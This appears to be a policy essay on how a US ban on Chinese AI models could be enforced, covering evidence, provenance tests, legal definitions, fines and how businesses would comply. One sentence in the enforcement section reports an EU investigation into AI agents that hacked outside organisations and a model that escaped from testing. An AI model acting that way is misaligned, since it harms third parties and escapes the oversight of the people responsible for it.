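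Billing records are most useful when a business buys access through a reseller, because resellers usually charge a different price for each model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for such access, tracks how much its customers use each model. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that OpenRouter's three most popular models in October 2026 were Chinese. Contracts may also become more common. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

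A weight file can provide the strongest proof. An investigator can run it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and compare the result with the fingerprint of the published original. Two different files practically never have the same fingerprint, so a match proves that the file is the published model. But changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so an altered model will not match.

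Finding a model's file also doesn't prove that a company used the model, because the company may have tested it once and rejected it. An investigator would want logs showing that a server loaded the file and used it to answer staff or customers. The BSA didn't have to prove use, because copyright law forbids the copying itself, even if nobody opens the program.

If the law requires proof that a company knew where its model came from, the company's own legal review may provide it. Cooley advises businesses to check the history of any weights that someone has modified or that came through an intermediary. A company that did so would have a record showing either that it searched honestly or when it learned the model's origin.

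Lawmakers could require businesses to keep such records. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A similar rule for the name, fingerprint and dates of use of each model would cost businesses little. A company that deleted a model before an inspection to hide its use would then have to delete the record too, which would be a separate violation.

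### When a model stops being the restricted one

Suppose the government restricts Heron, a fictional open-weight model with 100 billion weights, and an insurer downloads it. The insurer trains it further on old claims, then compresses it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from about 200 gigabytes to 50. Next, it merges this model with a version of Heron that a law firm had trained on contracts, by averaging the two models' weights. Finally, it trains a small American model on a million of the merged model's answers, a method called distillation.

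| Version | Does its fingerprint match Heron's? | Does it contain Heron's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copy | Yes | Yes |
| Further trained | No | Yes, slightly changed |
| Compressed | No | Yes, changed and rounded |
| Merged | No | Yes, averaged with those of another Heron model |
| Small American model trained on the answers | No | No |

The fingerprint stops matching at the first change, though the insurer's engineers would probably say they were still using Heron. Distillation is a bigger problem for a legal definition than merging. Merging models by averaging their weights usually works only if they have a common ancestor, so if one parent descends from Heron, the other probably does too. The distilled American model, however, has learned to imitate Heron's answers without containing any of its weights.

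Whether the restriction should cover the distilled model depends on why the government restricted Heron. If officials feared dependence on a Chinese supplier, they have little reason to object, because the insurer no longer needs Heron. If they feared a dangerous ability, distillation may have passed it on, and they would learn more by testing what the new model can do than by finding out which model it was distilled from.

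A hidden flaw is the hardest case. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. So an American model trained on Heron's answers would probably not pick up a hidden flaw this way, but it could still learn any flaw that was visible in the answers.

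Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill covers all four methods that the insurer used. As Zhou summarises it, a model counts as a derivative if its weights, parameters or training outputs are substantially derived from a restricted system. The existing DeepSeek ban, as AGORA summarises it, depends on who developed the AI, so someone could argue that a company that retrains a DeepSeek model becomes the developer of a new one.

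The bill's list of methods is fairly clear, but the word "substantially" is not. A million answers from Heron might be enough to make the American model a derivative, but the bill gives no minimum. Some minimum is necessary, because developers train new models on web pages that already contain a lot of text from older ones. Without one, almost every recent model would be a derivative of several others.

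Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has asked what counts as a Chinese model. Many existing models have mixed origins. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model, so the original weights were American and the new training data was Chinese. A few months later Microsoft released a retrained version of R1. A rule based on the last company to train the model would treat the first as Chinese and the second as American, while a rule based on the original weights would do the opposite. Section 1651 would apparently cover both models, because it counts both weights and outputs.

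Distillation also happens in the other direction. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's outputs. If a model's origin depends on whose outputs it was trained on, those models are partly American. Nobody in Congress is likely to accept that conclusion, which suggests that supporters of a ban care more about who controls the developer than about what the model was distilled from.

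Anthropic could make its accusation because it runs Claude and can see what each account does. It has since built a system to detect such bulk collection, and Zhou puts the system's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Without records of account activity, distillation is hard to prove. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for American claims in July 2026 that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3. The insurer ran Heron on its own servers, so Heron's developer would have no records of the million questions. An investigator would have to find records on the insurer's computers or hear about the questions from its staff.

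### Composer 2

Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its Cursor coding tool, in March 2026 without saying that the model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within about a day, a developer found an internal model name containing "kimi" in data from the service and posted it online. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, confirmed that Composer 2 started from an open-source base, but said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into that base. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start. Moonshot said that Anysphere had used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

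In November, Anysphere told the House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

None of this was illegal, but suppose a ban on Kimi had been in force and an investigator had visited one of Cursor's customers the day before the discovery. The investigator would have found invoices from Anysphere, Cursor in the software inventory and perhaps logs of requests to Cursor's servers. The customer would have had no weight file, and its engineers would not have known that Kimi was involved. All the evidence would have been genuine, but the investigator could not have told from it that the customer was using a model built on Kimi.

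The suppliers had the proof. Anysphere had its training records, and Fireworks presumably had a contract and bills. An investigator would therefore need the power to demand documents from the supplier and from the supplier's supplier. Section 1634 of the defence bill, as published by Bill Sponsor, would create a limited version of this power by letting the Pentagon make large AI contractors obtain security information from the developers of models they use.

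Few such cases will be this easy. The developer had a name to work from, and Anysphere admitted the truth almost immediately. War on the Rocks calls the global supply chain for AI software incredibly difficult to audit, partly because models are black boxes with tens of billions of parameters.

### Tests that identify a model

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the model's outputs sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, perhaps only because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have developed better tests, some of which need only the model's outputs while others need its weights.

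Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), in *LLMmap*, sent models carefully chosen questions and trained a classifier to identify each model from its answers. With eight questions, the classifier picked the right model from 42 versions more than 95 per cent of the time. This would help an investigator who suspects that a business is running a known model under a new name. The method is less suited to a heavily retrained model, which may no longer answer like any of the 42.

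Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena designed a test for that problem in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They gave two models the same prompts and checked whether both produced the same next word more often than unrelated models do. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. But the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that worry Congress, and derivatives may be much rarer among the businesses a government would search.

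As with random inspections, an accusation is less reliable when violations are rare. Let $R$ mean that a business's model derives from a restricted one, and $E$ that the test flags it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\text{not } R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)}.$$

Suppose the test flags 85 per cent of derivatives and 5 per cent of other models, so that a positive result multiplies the odds that a business ran a derivative by 17. If 2 per cent of businesses run a restricted derivative and officials test businesses at random, a flagged business has a 26 per cent chance of being guilty. If an informant's evidence has already raised the chance to 30 per cent, a positive result raises it to 88 per cent. That might be enough for a civil case, but a prosecutor would need more evidence.

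Tests on the weights can be much more conclusive. Training starts from random weights, and a retrained model keeps traces of its original starting point. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used these traces to calculate how likely a given similarity between two models would be if they had been trained separately. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Another version of their test works on models of different sizes, and it identified which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had used to start a smaller one. These tests would probably link the insurer's retrained and merged models to Heron, but they would not link the distilled model, because its weights come from a different starting point.

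A careless comparison of weights can still lead to a false accusation. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a South Korean start-up, claimed that a model from its competitor Upstage derived from one of Zhipu's, because some of their weights looked almost identical. These weights, which keep the numbers inside a model at a steady scale, tend to look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders, and the accuser apologised. Upstage could disprove the claim within days because it had trained the model itself and kept the records. A business that had only bought a model would depend on its supplier having kept such records.

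In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tested whether hosting companies serve the model they name. They compared answers from commercial services with answers from the original weights of four Llama models. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically caught an altered model 77 per cent of the time. It flagged 11 of the 31 services they checked, but compression or different settings can also change the answers, so a flag does not prove cheating.

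Unofficial resellers did worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three that claimed to sell access to well-known hosted models, and they failed about 46 per cent of the identity tests. A business that buys from such a reseller could be running a restricted model while its invoice lists a permitted one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it is hard to tell a model from a compressed version of itself by testing its answers alone. This is a problem for customers who paid for the full version, but it matters little for a ban, because a compressed copy of a restricted model is still restricted. An enforcer mostly needs to tell apart models from different developers, which is easier.

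In most of these studies, nobody had altered the models to defeat the test. The tests would be less accurate against a company that tried to defeat them, especially tests that rely on a model's answers. An enforcer should therefore use the tests to decide which businesses to investigate, and use weight files and training records to prove the case.

### Bright lines and broad standards

Lawmakers who ban certain AI models must decide how precisely to define them. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar, gave the standard analysis of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write than a broad standard, because lawmakers must settle the details in advance, but it takes less work to apply, because each company and court doesn't have to work out what it means. A precise rule is therefore worth the extra work when many people face the same question, as businesses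 would under a model ban.

A list of fingerprints for named weight files is the most precise rule. A company could search its servers against the list, and almost no innocent company would find a match. But the insurer's model would stop matching on its first day of training, and officials could not list every altered version. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

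A rule could instead cover every model whose weights descend from a listed one. That is still fairly precise, and investigators could often use the weights to prove descent. But even a small inherited part would count. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from a programme to develop home-grown models. It did so because Naver's entry read images with a component whose trained weights came from Qwen. That strictness suited a programme meant to fund Korean technology, but the same rule in a criminal law could punish a company for one minor component.

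Lawmakers could set a numerical threshold to avoid this. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anysphere used about three times as much as the original, by Robinson's figure, so Composer 2 would easily count as a new model. The Commission uses this test to determine who must document a model. It would work badly for a ban because computing power measures how much work a company did, not how much of Kimi remains.

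The term "substantially derived" avoids arbitrary numbers and can cover methods not yet invented. But a company cannot know in advance how a court will read it. Thomson Reuters's "substantially retrained" version of Qwen could still count as substantially derived from Qwen. Cautious companies might avoid permitted models with any Chinese ancestry. Criminal penalties would make the uncertainty worse, and courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid.

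It is probably best to give different businesses different definitions. Companies that train or sell derivatives know which model they started from and have the records, so they could reasonably be held to the broad definition. Their customers usually can't find out, so they should only have to check a public list of restricted models and known derivatives, and get a signed statement from each supplier. Under these rules, if Kimi had been a restricted model in March 2026, Anysphere would have been liable from the day it released Composer 2, but its customers would have been liable only if they kept using Composer 2 after officials added it to the list.

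## Penalties and who pays them

Even with solid proof of violations, liability deters a business only if the expected penalty exceeds what the business saves by using the restricted model. AI companies' published prices allow a rough estimate of that saving.

### How large a fine would have to be

Providers charge by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Suppose that a government restricts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger current model, and that a firm using it generates 10 billion output tokens a month. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gave its price as $0.87 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. The firm generates 120,000 million tokens a year, so the restricted model saves it

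$$120{,}000 \times (\$50 - \$0.87) \approx \$5.9\text{ million}.$$

The fine must exceed about $295 million if the yearly chance of punishment is 2 per cent, or about $59 million if the chance is 10 per cent.

Few firms face that choice. A firm that is happy with DeepSeek's answers could probably manage with a cheaper American model than Fable 5, which is meant for the hardest work. When the programmer Simon Willison compared prices in April 2026, DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model cost $0.28 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano cost $1.25. If an approved substitute costs $1 more per million tokens, the same firm saves only $120,000 a year by breaking the ban.

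Prices have also changed since July. DeepSeek (2026) announced new rates from 16 August. Its *Models & Pricing* now lists V4-Pro at $1.98 per million output tokens, or $3.96 at peak times, which fall in the American evening and night. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest version of Fable at $40.

| Substitute for the restricted model | Extra cost per million output tokens | Yearly saving from breaking the ban | Fine needed at a 2% chance | Fine needed at a 10% chance |
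|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 prices | $49.13 | $5.9 million | $295 million | $59 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, current off-peak prices | $38.02 | $4.6 million | $228 million | $46 million |
| An approved model that costs $1 more | $1.00 | $120,000 | $6 million | $1.2 million |

The required fine depends far more on the substitute than on the new prices. A government that made sure a cheap approved model existed could deter this firm with a fine of $6 million instead of $228 million.

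The example leaves out what providers charge for the text a model reads. If the firm's model reads three tokens for every one it writes, current input prices ($8 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $0.66 for V4-Pro) add about $2.6 million to the yearly saving over Fable, and the fine at 2 per cent rises to about $360 million. The example also leaves out the cost of replacing a model that engineers have built into a product, which would further raise the gain from disobeying.

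Hiding the model would reduce the saving. A firm that wanted secrecy could not buy from DeepSeek or another host, because the host would have a record of the account. This rules out hosts such as the one in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which charges much the same as DeepSeek for the same weights. The firm would instead have to pay for its own chips, electricity and maintenance, which Tom's Hardware notes is generally economical only for heavy, steady use. If this cost $1 million a year, the saving over Fable 5.2 would fall to $3.8 million.

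List prices also don't reflect differences in quality. A weaker model may need more attempts at a task, or more checking by staff. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that running Kimi and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its token use rose. That saving is far smaller than the 98 per cent that the July prices suggest.

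### Whether size or certainty matters more

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Real companies may respond more to one than the other, so a government needs to know whether to focus on writing bigger fines into law or on catching more violators.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) compares the two for American chemical plants that discharge wastewater. An earlier version (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) describes the data, which covered 508 large plants from 1995 to 2001. The plants had to report their own discharges, usually every month, so Earnhart and Friesen could compare each plant's pollution with its legal limit. They measured certainty by how often regulators imposed penalties, and severity by the size of those penalties.

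Where enforcement was already strong, increasing either one reduced pollution, and certainty did more. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one made pollution worse. The researchers think many managers obey partly because they believe they should, and that a small threat weakens this motive without scaring them enough to make up for it. A government that announced a modest fine for using a restricted model and rarely imposed it might therefore do worse than one that simply asked companies to stop. But the average plant discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, so most of these managers were deciding how far to stay within the law, while a firm weighing a $4.6 million saving would be deciding whether to break it.

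Studies using other methods have found different results. In a laboratory experiment, Friesen (2012) found that increasing the penalty deterred more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart 2012) found that regulated facilities were equally sensitive to the size and likelihood of fines. Visible punishment is probably more important outside the laboratory, because companies have to guess the odds from what happens to other companies, whereas experimenters can tell participants the exact odds.

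Research on inspections supports that view. Johnson (2017) reports in *Regulation by Shaming* that Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that environmental inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Claims Journal (2015) reports that a review by the Institute for Work and Health found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence about the general threat of an inspection. An agency that warned every early violator of a model ban instead of fining them would lose much of this effect.

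Fines alone may still fail to deter companies. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies, while combinations of measures consistently did. They recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education. Corporate crime is a very broad category, though, and they complain that researchers define it inconsistently, so the average may hide cases where fines worked well. The evidence as a whole favours moderate fines that companies regularly see others pay over enormous fines that nobody expects to be imposed.

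### Publicity as a penalty

Publicity can make a fine more effective. In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so it was largely chance whether a violator's penalties fell just above or just below it. Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, therefore compared workplaces near violators just above the cutoff with workplaces near violators just below it, looking within the same industry.

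The American Economic Association's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports that a press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces within about three miles. Johnson (2020) calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections for the same effect. The size of the effect is less certain than these figures imply, because his 2017 draft put the equivalent at only 40 inspections or more. The paper's online appendix also compares workplaces near penalties above and below the cutoff, whether or not a press release followed. Violations fell by about 0.4 from an average of 2.3 in that comparison, with a wide margin of error, though the estimates stayed negative for three years.

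The improvement appeared only where trade unions were strong. If managers had simply become more afraid of inspectors, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved as well. Johnson explains that bad publicity helped workers demand safer conditions, which they could do only if they had some bargaining power. So publicity works when the people who read it can harm the company.

Staff have little personal reason to object when their employer runs Qwen, and customers may not care either. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied the share prices of companies that British financial regulators had penalised. The companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. A 2011 version of the paper found that fines for harming outsiders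 had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. In a VoxEU column, the three conclude that regulators should fine companies much more heavily for harming outsiders, since reputational losses will not add to the penalty.

The "name and shame" plan that officials discussed in November 2026 would put pressure mainly on companies with well-known brands. A bank could lose a lot from being named in a press release if its customers feared that the Chinese model it used might leak their data. A software company that used the same model to test code would probably lose little, and its investors might not react at all if the ban was meant to prevent attacks on strangers.

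Publicity can also backfire by revealing how many companies disobey. In a study of property tax in Uganda, Manwaring and Regan (2024) found that telling people about others' tax behaviour made them less likely to comply, because they had overestimated how many others were paying. Simple reminders about enforcement worked better. A regulator enforcing a model ban would do better to publicise one company's $2 million fine than to report that a third of start-ups were ignoring the ban.

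### What existing laws charge and collect

No existing law fines ordinary American businesses just for running a restricted model, but laws on AI, trade and personal data suggest what penalties legislators might choose. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets the highest fines for prohibited practices, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A deployer that breaks its duties under the act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent, and a company that gives officials misleading information up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

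Since August, developers of general-purpose models have faced fines of up to 3 per cent or €15 million, Stan reports. The EU AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an October investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It was not clear whether the EU's AI Act covered a model that escaped from testing. Enforcement is so recent that companies have little record from which to judge their risk of a fine.

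SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets a much lower limit. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

American sanctions law allows a civil fine of about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A free download has a transaction value of zero, so the fixed amount would apply, and the total would depend on how officials counted violations, much as copyright damages depend on how a court counts works. A company that used a model for a year could be fined about $378,000 if officials counted only the download, or up to $138 million if they counted each day of use.

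The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover. The table applies each maximum to one violation by a firm with $1 billion in yearly revenue and shows the probability of punishment needed to deter the firm.

| Law | Maximum fine for this firm | Chance needed if the model saves $4.6 million | Chance needed if it saves $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
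| EU AI Act, duties of deployers | $30 million | 15% | 0.4% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Cannot deter | 12% |
| US sanctions law, free download | $378,000 | Cannot deter | 32% |
| EU data protection law | $40 million | 11% | 0.3% |

A fine based on turnover can therefore deter a large firm that has a decent substitute, even if audits are rare. None of these laws would reliably deter a firm that saved millions unless enforcers caught at least one violator in ten or counted each violation many times.

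The maximum penalty is also a poor guide to what companies pay. The Treasury announced about $1.5 billion in sanctions penalties in 2023, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and about $49 million in 2024. European data protection regulators impose over €1 billion in fines in a typical recent year, but much of that stays unpaid for a long time. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the American technology companies in Europe, has imposed more than €4 billion since 2020 but had collected only about €20 million by early 2026, because companies appeal and the courts have to confirm each fine. For a company that discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, a fine paid five years late is equivalent to paying 62 per cent of it on time.

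An order to make changes can cost a company more than a fine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), American companies paid $168 million in environmental fines in 2011, while enforcement actions made them invest about $19 billion in pollution control. ZTE, the Chinese telecoms maker, agreed in 2017 to a $1.19 billion penalty for illegal exports and kept operating. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut it off from American parts, and ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. Few American businesses depend on the government as much as ZTE depended on American chips, but a company with large federal contracts might fear losing them more than any fine in the table.

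### Firms that cannot pay

A small firm can ignore most of a large fine. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which shows that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, do too much of the dangerous activity and have less reason to insure themselves. If $A$ is what a firm can pay, Becker's condition becomes

$$p \times \min(F, A) > g.$$

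Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets saves $120,000 a year by using a restricted model. It cannot pay a fine of more than $2 million, so the yearly chance of punishment has to exceed 6 per cent for the expected fine to outweigh the savings. If the start-up has only $500,000, the chance has to exceed 24 per cent, which is far more than random audits of small firms could achieve.

The EU AI Act makes this worse by capping small firms' fines at the lower of the two maximums. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for breaking a deployer's duties. But the leniency has a purpose. Watson (2025) linked surprise OSHA inspections to census records and found that high fines reduced employment and made plants more likely to close, while low fines did the opposite. A bankrupt start-up also cannot pay its lenders or staff, who may have known nothing about the model.

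A government could instead make the firm's owners pay. Holding parent companies liable would stop a large company from setting up an empty subsidiary to run a restricted model, and holding a firm's buyers liable would make it harder for founders to close one company and continue in another. If outside investors and lenders were also liable, they would have to inspect the servers of every start-up they funded, and some would stop funding AI companies.

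Shavell's article also considers compulsory insurance and minimum assets. A firm that had to post a $5 million bond before selling an AI service would have something to lose. Such a bond could suit companies that host models or sell products built on them, but it would be unreasonable for a dentist who uses a chatbot. A firm whose insurer pays the fine has less reason to obey, so insurance helps only if the insurer either checks which models the firm runs and charges more for risky ones, or refuses to cover deliberate violations.

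The cheaper way to deter most small firms is to raise the chance of punishment, mainly through the companies that host their models. The government could also keep the lower maximum penalty for small firms but always take back what they saved by using the restricted model. An honest start-up could then survive a mistake, but no firm that was caught could keep its profit from the model.

### Firms that would rather not look

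Large companies can pay their fines, but the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a large fine may discourage them from checking what their own staff are doing. Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' violations whether or not it tried to stop them. Looking for violations deters some employees from breaking the rule, but it also creates evidence that makes the remaining violations easier for the government to discover. If that evidence raises the company's expected fines by more than deterrence lowers them, the company saves money by not looking.

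Suppose that ten teams in a company secretly use a restricted model and that the fine is $1 million per team. If the company never looks, the government has a 5 per cent chance of discovering each team. A yearly search would scare off four teams and find the other six, but the written findings would raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent for each of those six. The company's expected fines are

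$$10 \times 0.05 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$500{,}000$$

without a search and

$$6 \times 0.20 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$1.2\text{ million}$$

with one. A fine ten times larger would multiply both figures by ten and make looking even less attractive.

The usual remedy is a lower penalty for companies that report their own violations, but the discount has to be very large. In this example, once the company has found a team, staying silent costs it an expected $200,000, so it would report that team for any fine below $200,000, a discount of more than 80 per cent. To make it search, the six reduced fines together must be less than $500,000, or about $83,000 each. That is a discount of about 92 per cent, and the discount must be larger still to cover the cost of the search.

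Existing programmes differ in how much they reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The Treasury generally halves the starting penalty for sanctions violations, which would not be enough here. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of the fine if a company discovers a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, though the agency can still take back the money the company saved by not complying. The EU AI Act requires officials to consider whether a company reported its own violation and how far it cooperated, but it sets no particular reduction, so a company cannot work out in advance whether looking for violations is worth the risk.

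The EPA's approach would suit a ban on a model if the discount had two limits. It should end once the government has received a tip or announced an inspection, because otherwise companies would use a restricted model for years and confess just before an inspector arrived. It should also exclude violations that senior managers ordered. Arlen's argument concerns employees who act against the company's wishes, and a company does not need to search its servers to discover a violation that its board approved.

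Arlen and Kraakman later proposed combining the discount with separate penalties for companies that fail to monitor their staff or to report what they find. Under a model ban, these penalties would apply to a company that never searched, even if it had no violations, so companies would at least no longer benefit from staying ignorant. Lawmakers could also give companies that made a reasonable search a complete defence, as a knowledge-based duty would. That would make searching safe, but it would give a company no reason to tell the government what it found.

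### Punishing executives

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the loss, while the managers who chose the model may keep their bonuses or may already have left. In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee described a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a rarely caught offence is more than the company can pay. Threatening executives with prison avoids part of this trap, because few would accept even a small chance of it to reduce their employer's computing bill. The criminal half of prinz's proposal relies on this threat.

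Prosecutors would have to show who was responsible. At a large company, one engineer may download the weights, another may put them into a product, and a vice president may approve a budget that does not name the model. Specialists can end up with the blame. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a data breach from the government, and a judge later sentenced him to probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive when the company paid the hackers. If engineers and security staff expected the same treatment under a model ban, they would have another reason not to report what they found.

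American food and drug law avoids the problem of proof by holding executives responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse had rats, although he had delegated the cleaning. His fine was $250. A prison sentence under the same rule would be much too harsh for an executive whose supplier had hidden a restricted model inside a product.

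Certification is a better basis for holding executives liable. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully signs a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison. A model ban could require a named executive at each large company to certify every year that the company had searched its systems for restricted models and reported any it found. An executive who made an honest search would not be penalized, but one who lied or signed without asking could no longer blame an engineer.

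There is little direct evidence about how much the threat of personal punishment changes what companies do, though prosecutors do use it. The Regulatory Review reports that the managers convicted of environmental crimes in the year to September 2011 received a total of 89 years in prison. The EPA completed 250 criminal cases that year, so the average was about four months per case. Companies may shield their staff from the consequences. ZTE promised the Commerce Department that it would discipline the employees behind its illegal exports, but it paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. The department cut off ZTE's supply of American parts partly for that reason. A law on AI models could forbid companies from paying executives' personal fines.

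Personal liability may have the most effect at small firms, where the owner usually manages the business and knows which model it runs. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank may have an owner who also has a house, which the government could seize to collect a personal fine but not a fine on the company. But personal liability removes the protection that persuades people to risk starting companies, so a government would do better to reserve it for owners who deliberately broke the ban.

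## How businesses respond

At a large company, lawyers, buyers and security staff would carry out a ban on a model, and few of them gain anything from using a cheaper one. At a small company, the owner, who keeps the savings, often decides whether to obey.

### Carrying out a ban at a large company

Suppose a government order restricts Heron, the fictional open-weight model from the insurer example, and a bank with 20,000 staff uses it to sort customers' emails. The bank's lawyers would first work out what the order covers. The law firm Cooley already advises companies to check who owns a model's developer and whether trade restrictions apply to it, and to plan for changes in the rules. The order might clearly forbid Heron but be unclear about whether it covers a small model trained on Heron's answers. The lawyers would probably tell the bank to drop both, because the bank would blame them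 if it were fined but wouldn't credit them for any money it saved by keeping the small model.

The bank's IT staff would then have to find every copy of Heron. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that companies keep an inventory of their models and modified versions, with the source, licence, file fingerprints, hosting location and owner of each. A bank that already kept such an inventory could find the copies in a day, except any that staff had hidden or never recorded.

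The purchasing department can refuse to pay for a forbidden product, but it wouldn't see a free download. Security staff would have to block it, for example by making engineers get outside software from an internal store that rejects listed files. Companies already block some AI tools, though no law requires it. Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in 2023, after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that Microsoft employees could not use DeepSeek's app. The company was selling access to a DeepSeek model on its cloud at the time, so it objected to where the app sent data and what content it might produce, not to every use of the model. Such blocks work well against careless staff, but an engineer could still bring in Heron under another name.

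Training would tell engineers which models the order forbids and whom to ask about a doubtful one. The bank would also ask its software suppliers to promise in writing that their products contain no restricted model. Suppliers would owe the bank compensation if they broke the promise, so they would have a reason to demand the same promise from their own suppliers. The ban could then reach companies that no inspector visits. If Anysphere had made such a promise to Cursor's customers during a ban on Kimi, it would have breached it by releasing Composer 2. The promise offers the least protection when a small supplier signs without checking and has no money to pay compensation.

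The bank's insurer might ask about restricted models too. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had misstated how it protected its logins, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. A company that lied about running Heron could similarly lose its cover for an unrelated hack. Insurers are also becoming warier of AI in general, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. That wording excludes permitted models as well, so it gives a company little reason to avoid Heron in particular.

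### Why large companies may obey when the odds are low

Suppose Heron saves the bank $120,000 a year, the fine is $2 million and the yearly chance of punishment is 0.5 per cent. The expected fine is only $10,000, so in Becker's model the bank would ignore the ban. But it could also lose business if customers found out. If $L$ is the profit it would lose, it should obey when

$$p(F + L) > g.$$

If $L$ is $30 million, the expected loss is $0.005 \times \$32\text{ million} = \$160{,}000$, and the bank is better off obeying. A ten-person start-up with the same saving and no such customers still faces an expected fine of at most $10,000.

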